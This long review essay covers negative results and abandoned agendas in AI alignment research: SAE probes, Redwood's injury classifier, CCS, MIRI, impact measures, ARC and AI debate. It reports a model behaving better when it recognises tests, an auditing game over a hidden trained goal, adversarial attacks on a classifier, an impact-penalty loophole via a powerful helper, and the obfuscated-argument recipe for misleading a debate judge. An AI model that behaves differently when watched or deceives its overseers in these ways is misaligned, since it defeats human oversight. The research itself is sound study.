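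The disagreement depends largely on what people had expected of SAEs. Some had hoped for "enumerative safety", in which overseers search a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts for dangerous ones. Marks conceded that these people should probably change their minds substantially. He had less to revise, because he had only treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering loosely connected to the model's internal workings. He also thought that some of the evidence counted against interpretability in general. A linear probe used only as a classifier reveals nothing about how the model works, so its success suggests that detecting harmful prompts requires less understanding than researchers had supposed.

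### SAEs after the negative results

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, the researcher names a concept beforehand and then detects it, adds it to the model's output or removes it. In the tasks where they did well, the researcher is looking for concepts nobody has specified, such as the features of a headline that predict how many people click on it. Many methods work well for acting on a concept that has already been named, but a linear probe cannot suggest new concepts to investigate.

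This distinction fits the published results well, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* took much the same view in December 2025. It described SAEs as powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but recommended that people with a definite target build a dataset for it instead. But the distinction was drawn after the results were in, and other methods can also make discoveries. Logistic regression found the same two dataset flaws. In an "auditing game" that Marks had helped to run, teams searched for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning later proved a good alternative to SAEs. To show that SAEs are especially good at discovery, researchers would have to compare them with such methods across many problems, as Kantamneni's group did for classification.

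DeepMind's retrospective also discusses a safety test in which SAEs were not the best tool. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same example to argue that interpretability research should be tied to measurable tasks. However, DeepMind acknowledges a study in which SAEs seemed better than alternatives for classifying personal information, though not when only English data was used.

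Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so that, unlike in a real model, they could check which true directions an SAE recovered. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four types of SAE they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

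They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE random. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third allowed the decoder directions to move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The paper's headline comparison shows how little this mattered to the usual scores:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
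|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. It does not follow that trained SAEs are no better than noise, because the third version of the baseline can still learn quite a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. In a space with over two thousand dimensions, a random direction would almost never match a given concept that well.

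This matters more for auditing a model for hidden goals than for using SAEs to generate hypotheses about headlines. An auditor needs to know that a latent reflects something the model uses, and a readable label is weaker evidence of that than it seemed. A researcher studying headlines can check each hypothesis on new headlines, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the concept.

Researchers have nonetheless kept using SAEs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features as fixed reference points for comparing and auditing models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the DeepMind team's change of direction, defends the larger ambition, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits inside networks.

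The evidence refutes the prediction that probes built from current sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would generalise better than ordinary probes, but it doesn't show that SAEs have failed overall. For detecting a concept that researchers can name and label, an older method that takes less compute is usually better. A complete inventory of a model's concepts looks much less achievable than it did in 2023, though nobody has shown that it is impossible. Whether SAEs are useful as a discovery tool remains an open question.

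### Redwood's injury classifier

In its first adversarial training project, the alignment research organisation Redwood Research tried to build a system that, as far as its researchers could tell, never produced a story continuation in which somebody got hurt. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed continuations, and a classifier had to reject any that included an injury. The injuries stood in for a catastrophe that is hard to define formally and must not happen even once. Redwood thought success would be the first demonstration of such reliability in a deep learning system.

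In adversarial training, people look for inputs that fool a model, and developers then train the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built tools to help contractors find such inputs, including one that suggested changes to individual words. They reported that the classifier could use a very strict threshold for filtering text without making the remaining text much worse. According to figures cited in the forum discussion of the project, filtering reduced the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.002%.

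That is a large improvement, but the rate on ordinary text is little evidence of what happens when someone is trying to cause a failure. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) acknowledged that the project had fallen short of its aim and gave an example of an egregious failure. Redwood also came to think the tone of its original announcement was too positive for its results.

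One of Redwood's early figures gave a misleading impression of how much its tools helped. Redwood had reported that contractors using the tools could fool the classifier from before adversarial training every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, which it described as about 1,000 times cheaper. A reader objected that the comparison was with a process that found failures only 0.003% of the time, apparently by checking ordinary outputs, and that people looking for failures without the tools would surely do much better. Redwood agreed. When it compared contractors with and without the tools, the tools made them about twice as fast at finding failures, which were fairly weak ones. Redwood's own researchers thought the tools helped them much more with egregious failures, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

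The correction establishes that this system was not reliable enough against these attacks, but not that adversarial training cannot produce such reliability. A Redwood researcher listed changes worth trying, including defining the task differently and training the story-writing model itself, but said these would mean more or less starting again and that the team expected to learn faster in simpler settings. The models of the time may also have been part of the problem. When a reader gave GPT-3 the egregious example and asked directly whether it contained violence or injury, it got the answer wrong too. The 2022 result does not show how well a far more capable classifier would do.

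Redwood did not resume the project in that form, and its research has changed direction several times since. The correction does not seem to have hurt its reputation among forum readers. One later praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results, and thought it had made no similar mistake since. This is only one reader's opinion, but it might encourage researchers who worry that being open about a failure will count against them.

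### Contrast-consistent search

People can train a probe on labelled examples only when they know the right answers, but a central worry in alignment is that models may know things their overseers don't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an attempt to find a model's knowledge without labels. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

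The method takes a question such as "Is Paris in France?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and fits a probe that turns each set of activations into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". The probe minimises the average over many questions of

$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

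The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The method first normalises the activations for the two versions separately, to keep the probe from simply detecting which version ends in "Yes".

The claim was that a probe satisfying these conditions would track what the model knows. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the conditions do not single out knowledge. A probe can satisfy them by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose it gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when a question is about sport, and the reverse when it isn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned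 nothing about the right answers.

This proof leaves open whether a simple probe on real activations would find knowledge anyway, perhaps because knowledge is more prominent than the alternatives. Farquhar's group tested this and found settings in which CCS and similar methods detected some other prominent feature instead. They concluded that existing unsupervised methods were insufficient, and proposed sanity checks for future ones. They also hypothesised that future methods would face the same difficulty, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. Summaries of the paper should keep this hypothesis separate from the conclusion about existing methods.

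Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that, after normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. It normalises the activations within clusters to reduce the influence of such distracting features. Better normalisation can help when the distraction is something like topic or wording. It is harder to see how it would help with simulated characters, whose beliefs may be just as consistent as the model's own.

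Supervised probes have done well where labels exist. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research on detecting deception, in which linear probes again did better than SAE probes. But this doesn't supersede CCS, which was meant to work where nobody can supply the labels. CCS looks refuted in its plain form, but the problem it addressed remains.

### What made the reports usable

Each of these reports tested a claim specific enough to be wrong. Two of the claims were comparatively easy to refute. Redwood wanted no failures at all, so a single bad one was enough, and the argument for CCS depended on consistency identifying knowledge, so it failed once another consistent property was found. SAE researchers claimed an advantage over other methods, which is much harder to refute. Testing that claim took a large collection of tasks and competent versions of the alternatives, and the result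 still applies only to the kind of task tested.

A negative result also requires a serious attempt to make the losing method work. After disappointing first results, Smith's team trained new SAEs on chat data, in case the original ones had missed concepts specific to conversation. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might have helped SAE probes. They also cite a study in which a modified version beat the baselines on safety-related data, although those baselines used only the last token. Details like these let later readers judge whether the problem was the method itself or the way it was tried.

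Stating the decision separately from the result was also useful. The DeepMind team left SAE research partly because it had other promising work to do. A student with a good idea for fixing a known defect is in a different position, and the team said it would welcome such projects. LessWrong's curators said they promoted the report partly because its authors seemed well calibrated about how much to change their minds.

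Most of the tests can also be rerun. Later researchers can try a new SAE on the harmful-intent task, compare it with Korznikov's partly random versions, or apply Farquhar's sanity checks to a new way of finding knowledge. Rerunning the tests matters because the published failures cover a narrow range of models. The two main SAE studies used open models with eight or nine billion parameters, and the Redwood and CCS experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so a failure record should name the models as well as the method.

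## Why were whole research agendas dropped, and how well was it explained?

Research agendas tend to end over several years, and the people who leave them usually give more than one reason. Most of the reasons are of four kinds: a technical obstacle, slow progress, a changed forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, and a loss of people or money. A successor can conclude that the idea fails only if the reason was a technical obstacle, since the other three depend on the researchers' forecasts and circumstances.

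### MIRI's private programme

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started a new research programme alongside agent foundations, its older theoretical work. Nate Soares publicly described the new programme's aims at length in *2018 Update* (2018). Developers build most modern AI by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the reasoning that results, and it is hard to inspect. MIRI wanted another general-purpose way to build capable systems that people could understand and steer from the outset. It also looked for parts of thinking that researchers could make transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and wrote software to test its intuitions about alignment.

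The purpose was what Soares called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or the best mathematician of 1700, gets confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, while a student who has learned the later concepts does not. MIRI hoped to clarify notions like "optimisation" in the same way, then pass the clearer concepts to the people who would need them before building advanced AI.

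This is a reasonable goal, but it is hard to tell when work toward it is failing. Soares admitted that, for now, people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He did report a solution to the original version of an older problem, about how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

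In the same update, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. He explained the worry behind this policy with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error can be. It doesn't make the calculation faster, so an insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though one can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own insights would resemble.

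Other reasons for not publishing were more mundane. Researchers at closed retreats reported that they thought more freely when nothing they said would get out. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into three lines of equations.

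Soares openly acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. It would also deprive other researchers of insights they could have built on, and keeping secrets would itself take extra work. He expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full. But his list covers only research that is going well, or at least continuing. If the programme failed, nobody would distil its results, and whatever MIRI had learned about which approaches don't work would stay unpublished.

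### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI still believed it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

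Few organisations are this candid about a flagship project, and Soares deserves credit for admitting his uncertainty. But a successor would need to know which explanation is right. If MIRI carried out a good plan badly, a better-organised team should try again, whereas a flaw in the theory would be a reason not to. Soares did say that MIRI dropped the agenda partly because progress was slow relative to how soon AGI (AI with general abilities at least comparable to a human's) might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some of the staff set out to rescue the work.

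Money does not seem to have been a reason for the change. MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and smaller sums from others, and it decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. Some staff left, but they did so because MIRI was changing direction.

The statement contains almost nothing about the research itself. A reader who wants to design an alternative to gradient descent can learn from it that talented people spent about three years on the problem and mostly gave up, but not which designs they tried or where those designs failed. One outside observer of the field recalled that "there was a non-public agenda that involved Haskell programmers" (Haskell is a programming language) and knew little more about it.

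MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), published nine days after the statement, softened even the main finding. It reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and a search for new approaches. This is accurate, but someone who read only the newsletter would conclude that the programme was slow and would not learn that MIRI suspected the theory might be at fault.

Some readers also misunderstood which research MIRI had given up. One thought the statement meant that most of MIRI's effort no longer went into anything like its pre-2017 work. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf that agent foundations was continuing and that the cuts applied to the newer programme. Outsiders could easily make this mistake because they knew MIRI for its published work, and the announcement was mostly about work they had never seen. The phrase "largely failed" referred to the newer programme, so citing it as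 a verdict on agent foundations is wrong.

MIRI's next change of direction had different causes. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI began in 2023 to prioritise policy and public communication over research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and policymakers and the public were more receptive to warnings than they had expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52.

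These reasons concern time and opportunity and would have applied whichever technical approach MIRI had been pursuing, so they are not evidence against any particular one. The update also includes a footnote by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member who disagreed with the decision. She thought research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run and should turn towards supporting regulation. Publishing a dissent like this takes little effort and shows later readers that informed insiders could look at the same facts and choose differently.

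The update mentions that MIRI gave the 2017 programme some smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022, but not what came of the attempts to rescue it. In its more recent appeal to donors, MIRI cited its technical governance team and a book as its latest output, and warned that funding it means paying for experiments, many of which fail. That is a respectable way to run a research group, but it would be more useful to everyone else if MIRI described the failed experiments.

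### What had MIRI been planning?

In 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, began publishing a five-part retrospective on the last decade of alignment research. He argues that the field gave up seeking deep scientific understanding in favour of improving existing systems, and that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up the capabilities they had hoped to stay ahead of. He also thinks Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more of its money in the early years, when it favoured more prestigious institutions. Ngo now works on agent foundations, and acknowledges that he might seem to be promoting his own field.

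The most popular reply to the first part came from Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2004. He thought Ngo was too kind to MIRI. In Dai's view, MIRI had planned for a small team to build a self-improving "Friendly AI", and more money in 2016 would have funded an attempt. Ngo asked for a source showing that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited a plan that MIRI had stated around 2013 and something a former MIRI researcher had told him, and said that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving, or had largely moved, to a plan for a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task. Another participant found this hard to reconcile with an interview in which Yudkowsky described doing his crying in 2015, apparently because he had concluded by then that the situation was hopeless.

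Ngo at first suspected Dai of overstating the case. But in the second part of the retrospective, *What just happened?* (2026), he writes that, as he understands it, MIRI was trying to build AGI itself, and he refers readers to Dai's comment for details. He may well be right to have changed his mind. But anyone who cites the retrospective for this will be relying on Dai's comment, which is based on a missing retraction and a private conversation.

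The same people and others had discussed this shortly before, in the comments under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). One participant, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, recalled that the plan had always been to make technical progress, build up a public research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. This person understood MIRI's confidential years much less well. A former insider recalled discussions of "pivotal acts", such as using an aligned AI to melt all the world's GPUs (the chips that AI runs on), but was unsure how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. Someone else tentatively dated the switch to the more limited AI to around 2016. After objections, Dai removed the words "take over the world" from his description of the plan. He remarked that it now takes hard-to-find evidence to establish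 something everyone on the site knew 12 years earlier.

MIRI's own documents don't settle the matter. In 2018 Soares wrote of carrying the new understanding to "those who will need it" before AGI is built, which suggests that he expected someone else to build it, but he wrote this two years after the date in dispute. The short history in the 2024 update covers community-building, agent foundations and the 2017 programme, but not whether MIRI still meant to build AGI itself after it turned to alignment in about 2003.

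Whether MIRI meant to build Friendly AI itself still matters, because people are drawing lessons from the plan. Dai argues that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. A small team could not be confident of having found every hidden flaw, it would have ended up with enormous power, and most of the world would not have trusted it with the job. Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, replied that listing a plan's faults doesn't refute it if the alternatives are worse. Ngo defended the plan as having failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agency before building anything. If MIRI only ever intended to supply theory to others, most of Dai's objections don't apply to it. If it intended to build the system, a small group with a similar plan today has more to worry about than whether the mathematics works out. MIRI could have prevented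 this dispute by publishing a dated statement of who was supposed to build the AI, and another when that changed.

### Factored cognition at Ought

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones, even if each person sees only a small part of the whole. The hypothesis matters for alignment because an overseer who can't judge a long piece of AI reasoning might still be able to judge each step. Amplification and debate both rely on a similar hypothesis.

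Ought began by using people in place of AI systems. In its relay programming experiments, a programmer worked on a problem for a few minutes and then handed it to a stranger, who had only the code and notes left behind. In other experiments, participants judged an argument about a longer text one step at a time. Some relays solved their problems, but each newcomer had to spend part of a short turn working out what the last person had meant. An argument can also mislead through the way its steps fit together, even when each step looks fine alone. The results could not show whether the problem was decomposition itself or a failure to find good ways of dividing up the work.

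Language models then became good enough to do the small tasks, and they cost far less than recruited participants. Ought moved on to building Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising research papers, which later became a separate company. Elicit kept some of the original idea, since its developers broke research questions into steps that a model could carry out and a user could check. Ought had good practical reasons for the change, but it left unclear whether the original hypothesis was right.

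One of the people behind amplification has come closer to giving an explanation. When he compared a forecast he made in 2015 with the world of 2023, he thought his biggest mistake had been to overrate splitting tasks up relative to letting a model work through everything in a single chain of thought. The comparison is good evidence that decomposition is less necessary for making AI capable than he had supposed. But what matters for oversight is whether people can supervise a very long chain of thought without breaking it up, which is a separate question.

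### Impact measures

Work on impact measures left a much better technical record, with definitions precise enough for other researchers to find faults in them. Most versions give the agent its ordinary reward minus a penalty,

$$R(s,a) - \lambda D,$$

where $s$ is the current state of the world, $a$ is the agent's action, $D$ measures how far the action moves things from some baseline, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight, and each choice can go wrong.

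To write relative reachability in this form, let $\rho(x;y)$ be a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. The measure is then

$$D_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\, 0\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of all states, $s$ is the state the agent has brought about and $s'$ is the baseline state. Attainable utility takes a set of $N$ auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task, and compares how well the agent could pursue each one after acting with how well it could after doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

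$$D_{AU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Suppose an agent could score 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another if it does nothing. If it smashes a vase on the way to its target, it could score only 7 and 6, so the penalty is 1.5. If it seizes a warehouse full of materials, it could score 14 and 10, so the penalty is 4. Because this version uses the absolute value, it penalizes the agent for gaining power as well as for losing options. The weight $\lambda$ is awkward to set. If smashing the vase earns 2 extra points of reward, an agent with $\lambda = 1$ will smash it and an agent with $\lambda = 2$ will not, but with a large enough $\lambda$ the agent does nothing useful.

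The choice of baseline caused most of the known failures. If designers compare the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. If designers instead compare the world with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

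Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives but creates another problem. An agent that opens the front door on its way out has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase, because by then the open door is part of the baseline. Stuart Armstrong pointed out another loophole in the attainable utility penalty. Because the penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, the agent might build a powerful helper and then restrict itself until its own abilities look unchanged.

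These findings refuted particular combinations of baseline and measure but did not end the research, and in several cases the same researchers proposed a repair. Attainable utility even gave good results in a more complex, game-like environment, with an auxiliary goal that nobody had designed by hand. The 2021 survey of impact regularisers presented the open problems as future work. After that, the researchers gradually took up other subjects (Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility, went on to theorems about power-seeking), and the field turned to language models. A language model has no ready list of reachable states and no obvious way of doing nothing, so the definitions did not carry over easily. That may be the best explanation for why the work faded, but it is an inference from what people did next. A newcomer can easily find the failure cases, but not an agreed answer to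 whether a penalty for side effects could ever be good enough.

### The Alignment Research Center

Unlike the others, the Alignment Research Center has narrowed its agenda in response to known obstacles rather than dropping it. It aimed to define formally what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour. A proof would be ideal, but hardly anything interesting about a large network can be proved, so the centre looked for something weaker. Suppose two signals inside a network are active 30% and 50% of the time. Without further information, a sensible guess is that both are active together 15% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. If someone then shows that both respond to the same feature of the input, the guess should go up. On this view, an explanation is a collection of such corrections that leads to a good estimate.

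Developers might use explanations of this kind to detect when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, and to estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs usually takes about a billion tests to find, but developers could in principle find it from an explanation without running any tests.

Objections published in 2025 concerned both halves of the plan. Some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation much shorter than the network itself, and finding one may take more computation than training the network did. Detecting abnormal reasons for behaviour requires a way to tell dangerous departures from the old explanation apart from harmless ones caused by new situations. Estimating rare failures requires a formal description of what counts as a catastrophe and of the inputs the model will receive, and nobody has either.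 These objections are reasons to think the plan is difficult, not proofs that it is impossible, so a more efficient way of finding explanations would weaken some of them.

The centre later organised its work around a more concrete goal, which it calls competing with sampling. The task is to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. Sampling is a demanding benchmark, and its error shrinks predictably (four times as many samples halve it). Failure is therefore easier to recognise than in the earlier programme, where researchers could always hope that they would soon find the right definition of an explanation. Meeting the new goal would not by itself answer the objection about harmless novelty, so a gap remains between it and the original safety applications.

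### Running out of people and money

Coordinal Research set out to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe a task in ordinary language, for example replicating a published result with one change. The system would then set up the computers, write the code, run the experiments and return a report with a record that people could check. Coordinal expected AI to speed up research anyway and thought it better for this to happen sooner in safety work.

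Coordinal's founder wound the company down in 2026 and wrote a postmortem that is unusually specific about money and people. The company raised $125,000. The founder estimates that more than half of a sum like that goes on computing and contractors, which leaves too little to pay two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. The founder parted from two successive co-founders within about four months, spent much of the rest of the time on grant applications, and burned out. A large funder finally turned down a $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience.

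The technical results, however, were improving. Near the end, the founder ran the system on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches the reference solution. The average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over a month, at a cost of about $30,000, with the same underlying language model. These are the founder's own figures, with outliers removed, and newer models already match or beat them. The app was in a worse state. A friend who tried it couldn't work out the interface, though improving that would have taken much less work than inventing automated research.

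Another reason was that several of Coordinal's tools became redundant when AI companies built similar features into their own products, so the founder came to think that outsiders can rarely build such tools faster than the large laboratories. This should worry a successor more than the lack of money. It is a reason not to start the same company again, but it doesn't weaken the case for automating safety research.

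| Work | Technical obstacle | Slow progress | Changed timelines | People or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Possible, but MIRI was unsure | Yes | Progress too slow for the time MIRI expected | No |
| MIRI's turn to policy | None specific to one approach | Yes, across the whole field | Yes | No |
| Ought's factored cognition | Difficulties, but no clear verdict | Unclear | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
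| Impact measures | Yes, for particular versions | Unclear | Not a stated reason | Researchers moved to other subjects |
| Alignment Research Center (narrowed) | Yes, argued but not proved | Unclear | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
| Coordinal | None that refutes the idea | Partly | No | Yes |

Impact measures have the best-documented obstacles, although nobody announced that the work had ended. MIRI made the frankest announcement about ending an agenda, in 2020, but gave no technical detail. Researchers developing a successor to impact measures can start by checking whether a new definition handles the open door and powerful helper examples. Anyone who wants to resume MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent would do best to ask someone who was at MIRI at the time.

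## When has a dropped alignment idea come back?

When people say an alignment idea failed, they have usually seen only one version fail. Later researchers may find a version without the fault, as happened with debate between AI systems. Developers may also adopt something similar to an old idea for unrelated reasons, as happened with quantilizers. In both cases only part of the original idea came back, and identifying that part takes a little mathematics.

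### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems. Both see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, though both may give the same answer. Developers would train the systems on these games, and afterwards could ask for an answer without a debate.

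The example debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of arguments for each place, but doesn't need one if both players are good enough, because each has already attacked the weakest point in the other's case. This depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

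Counting primes shows how much a short debate could settle in principle. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it in two, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge can test. For a 100-digit number this takes about 330 rounds, although nobody could count the primes one by one. Irving and colleagues proved that debates can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

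The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Bob needs it to work out the right count for each half himself, because otherwise he can't tell which half's count is wrong.

The paper's one reported experiment did not test this assumption. An image classifier acted as judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, and to 74.4% otherwise. This is encouraging, but both players could see the whole image, so the honest one never faced a lie that was too hard to refute.

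### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials of debate with people, who argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The dishonest debaters found several loopholes, and the team changed the rules to close them. For instance, debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant, so the team let the opponent question a copy of the debater who had not seen the rest of the debate.

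But the team found no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments. For example, a standard test can quickly show that the product of two huge primes is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, by arguing that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, they would have to learn something about the factors. If they could do this reliably at every split, they could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This game is much like the one about counting primes, except that Bob has to guess which half is wrong.

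Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They also gave a more general recipe. A debater defending a false claim $F$ picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can judge, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.) To break up either assertion $X$, the debater picks a new statement $B$ and asserts both "if $B$, then $X$" and "if that conditional is true, then $X$". If $X$ is true, both new assertions are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether $B$ is true. Every round therefore doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one of them false.

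After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and neither debater knows which one is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often as long. If an honest argument needs all of its 1,024 steps, a dishonest opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere, and to the judge the argument looks almost the same as one that does contain a mistake.

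As far as the team could tell, debaters could build such arguments for every physics question it had studied. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the 2018 hope had been too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably expose any flaw. The argument must therefore be small enough to search or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". They thought that many important decisions could not be justified with either kind of argument, and that amplification probably had the same problem. They also thought it might be better to study when people can trust what a model has learned from data.

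Barnes and Christiano gave up the hope that a short debate could check almost any argument, including one too long for anyone to write out, but other researchers went on testing debate with language models and got some positive results.

### How prover-estimator debate works

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) made the first advance on the theory. It presented protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But debaters had to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, so this did not restore the hope of checking very long arguments.

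The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) then put the 2020 problem into the same mathematical framework. It proposed letting the second debater challenge the first to solve related problems that had a planted solution, to test whether problems of that type were solvable. According to the post, this works in some cases and fails in others.

The following year, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) published a different protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is now the "prover" and Bob the "estimator". In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows.

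1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims jointly. He can say, for instance, that each one is probably true although exactly one of them is false.
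4. The rules compare these new probabilities with the one Bob gave before. If they imply that the earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they imply the opposite, she loses.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob's probability was off in the direction she said.

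Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency gains more than she has lost.

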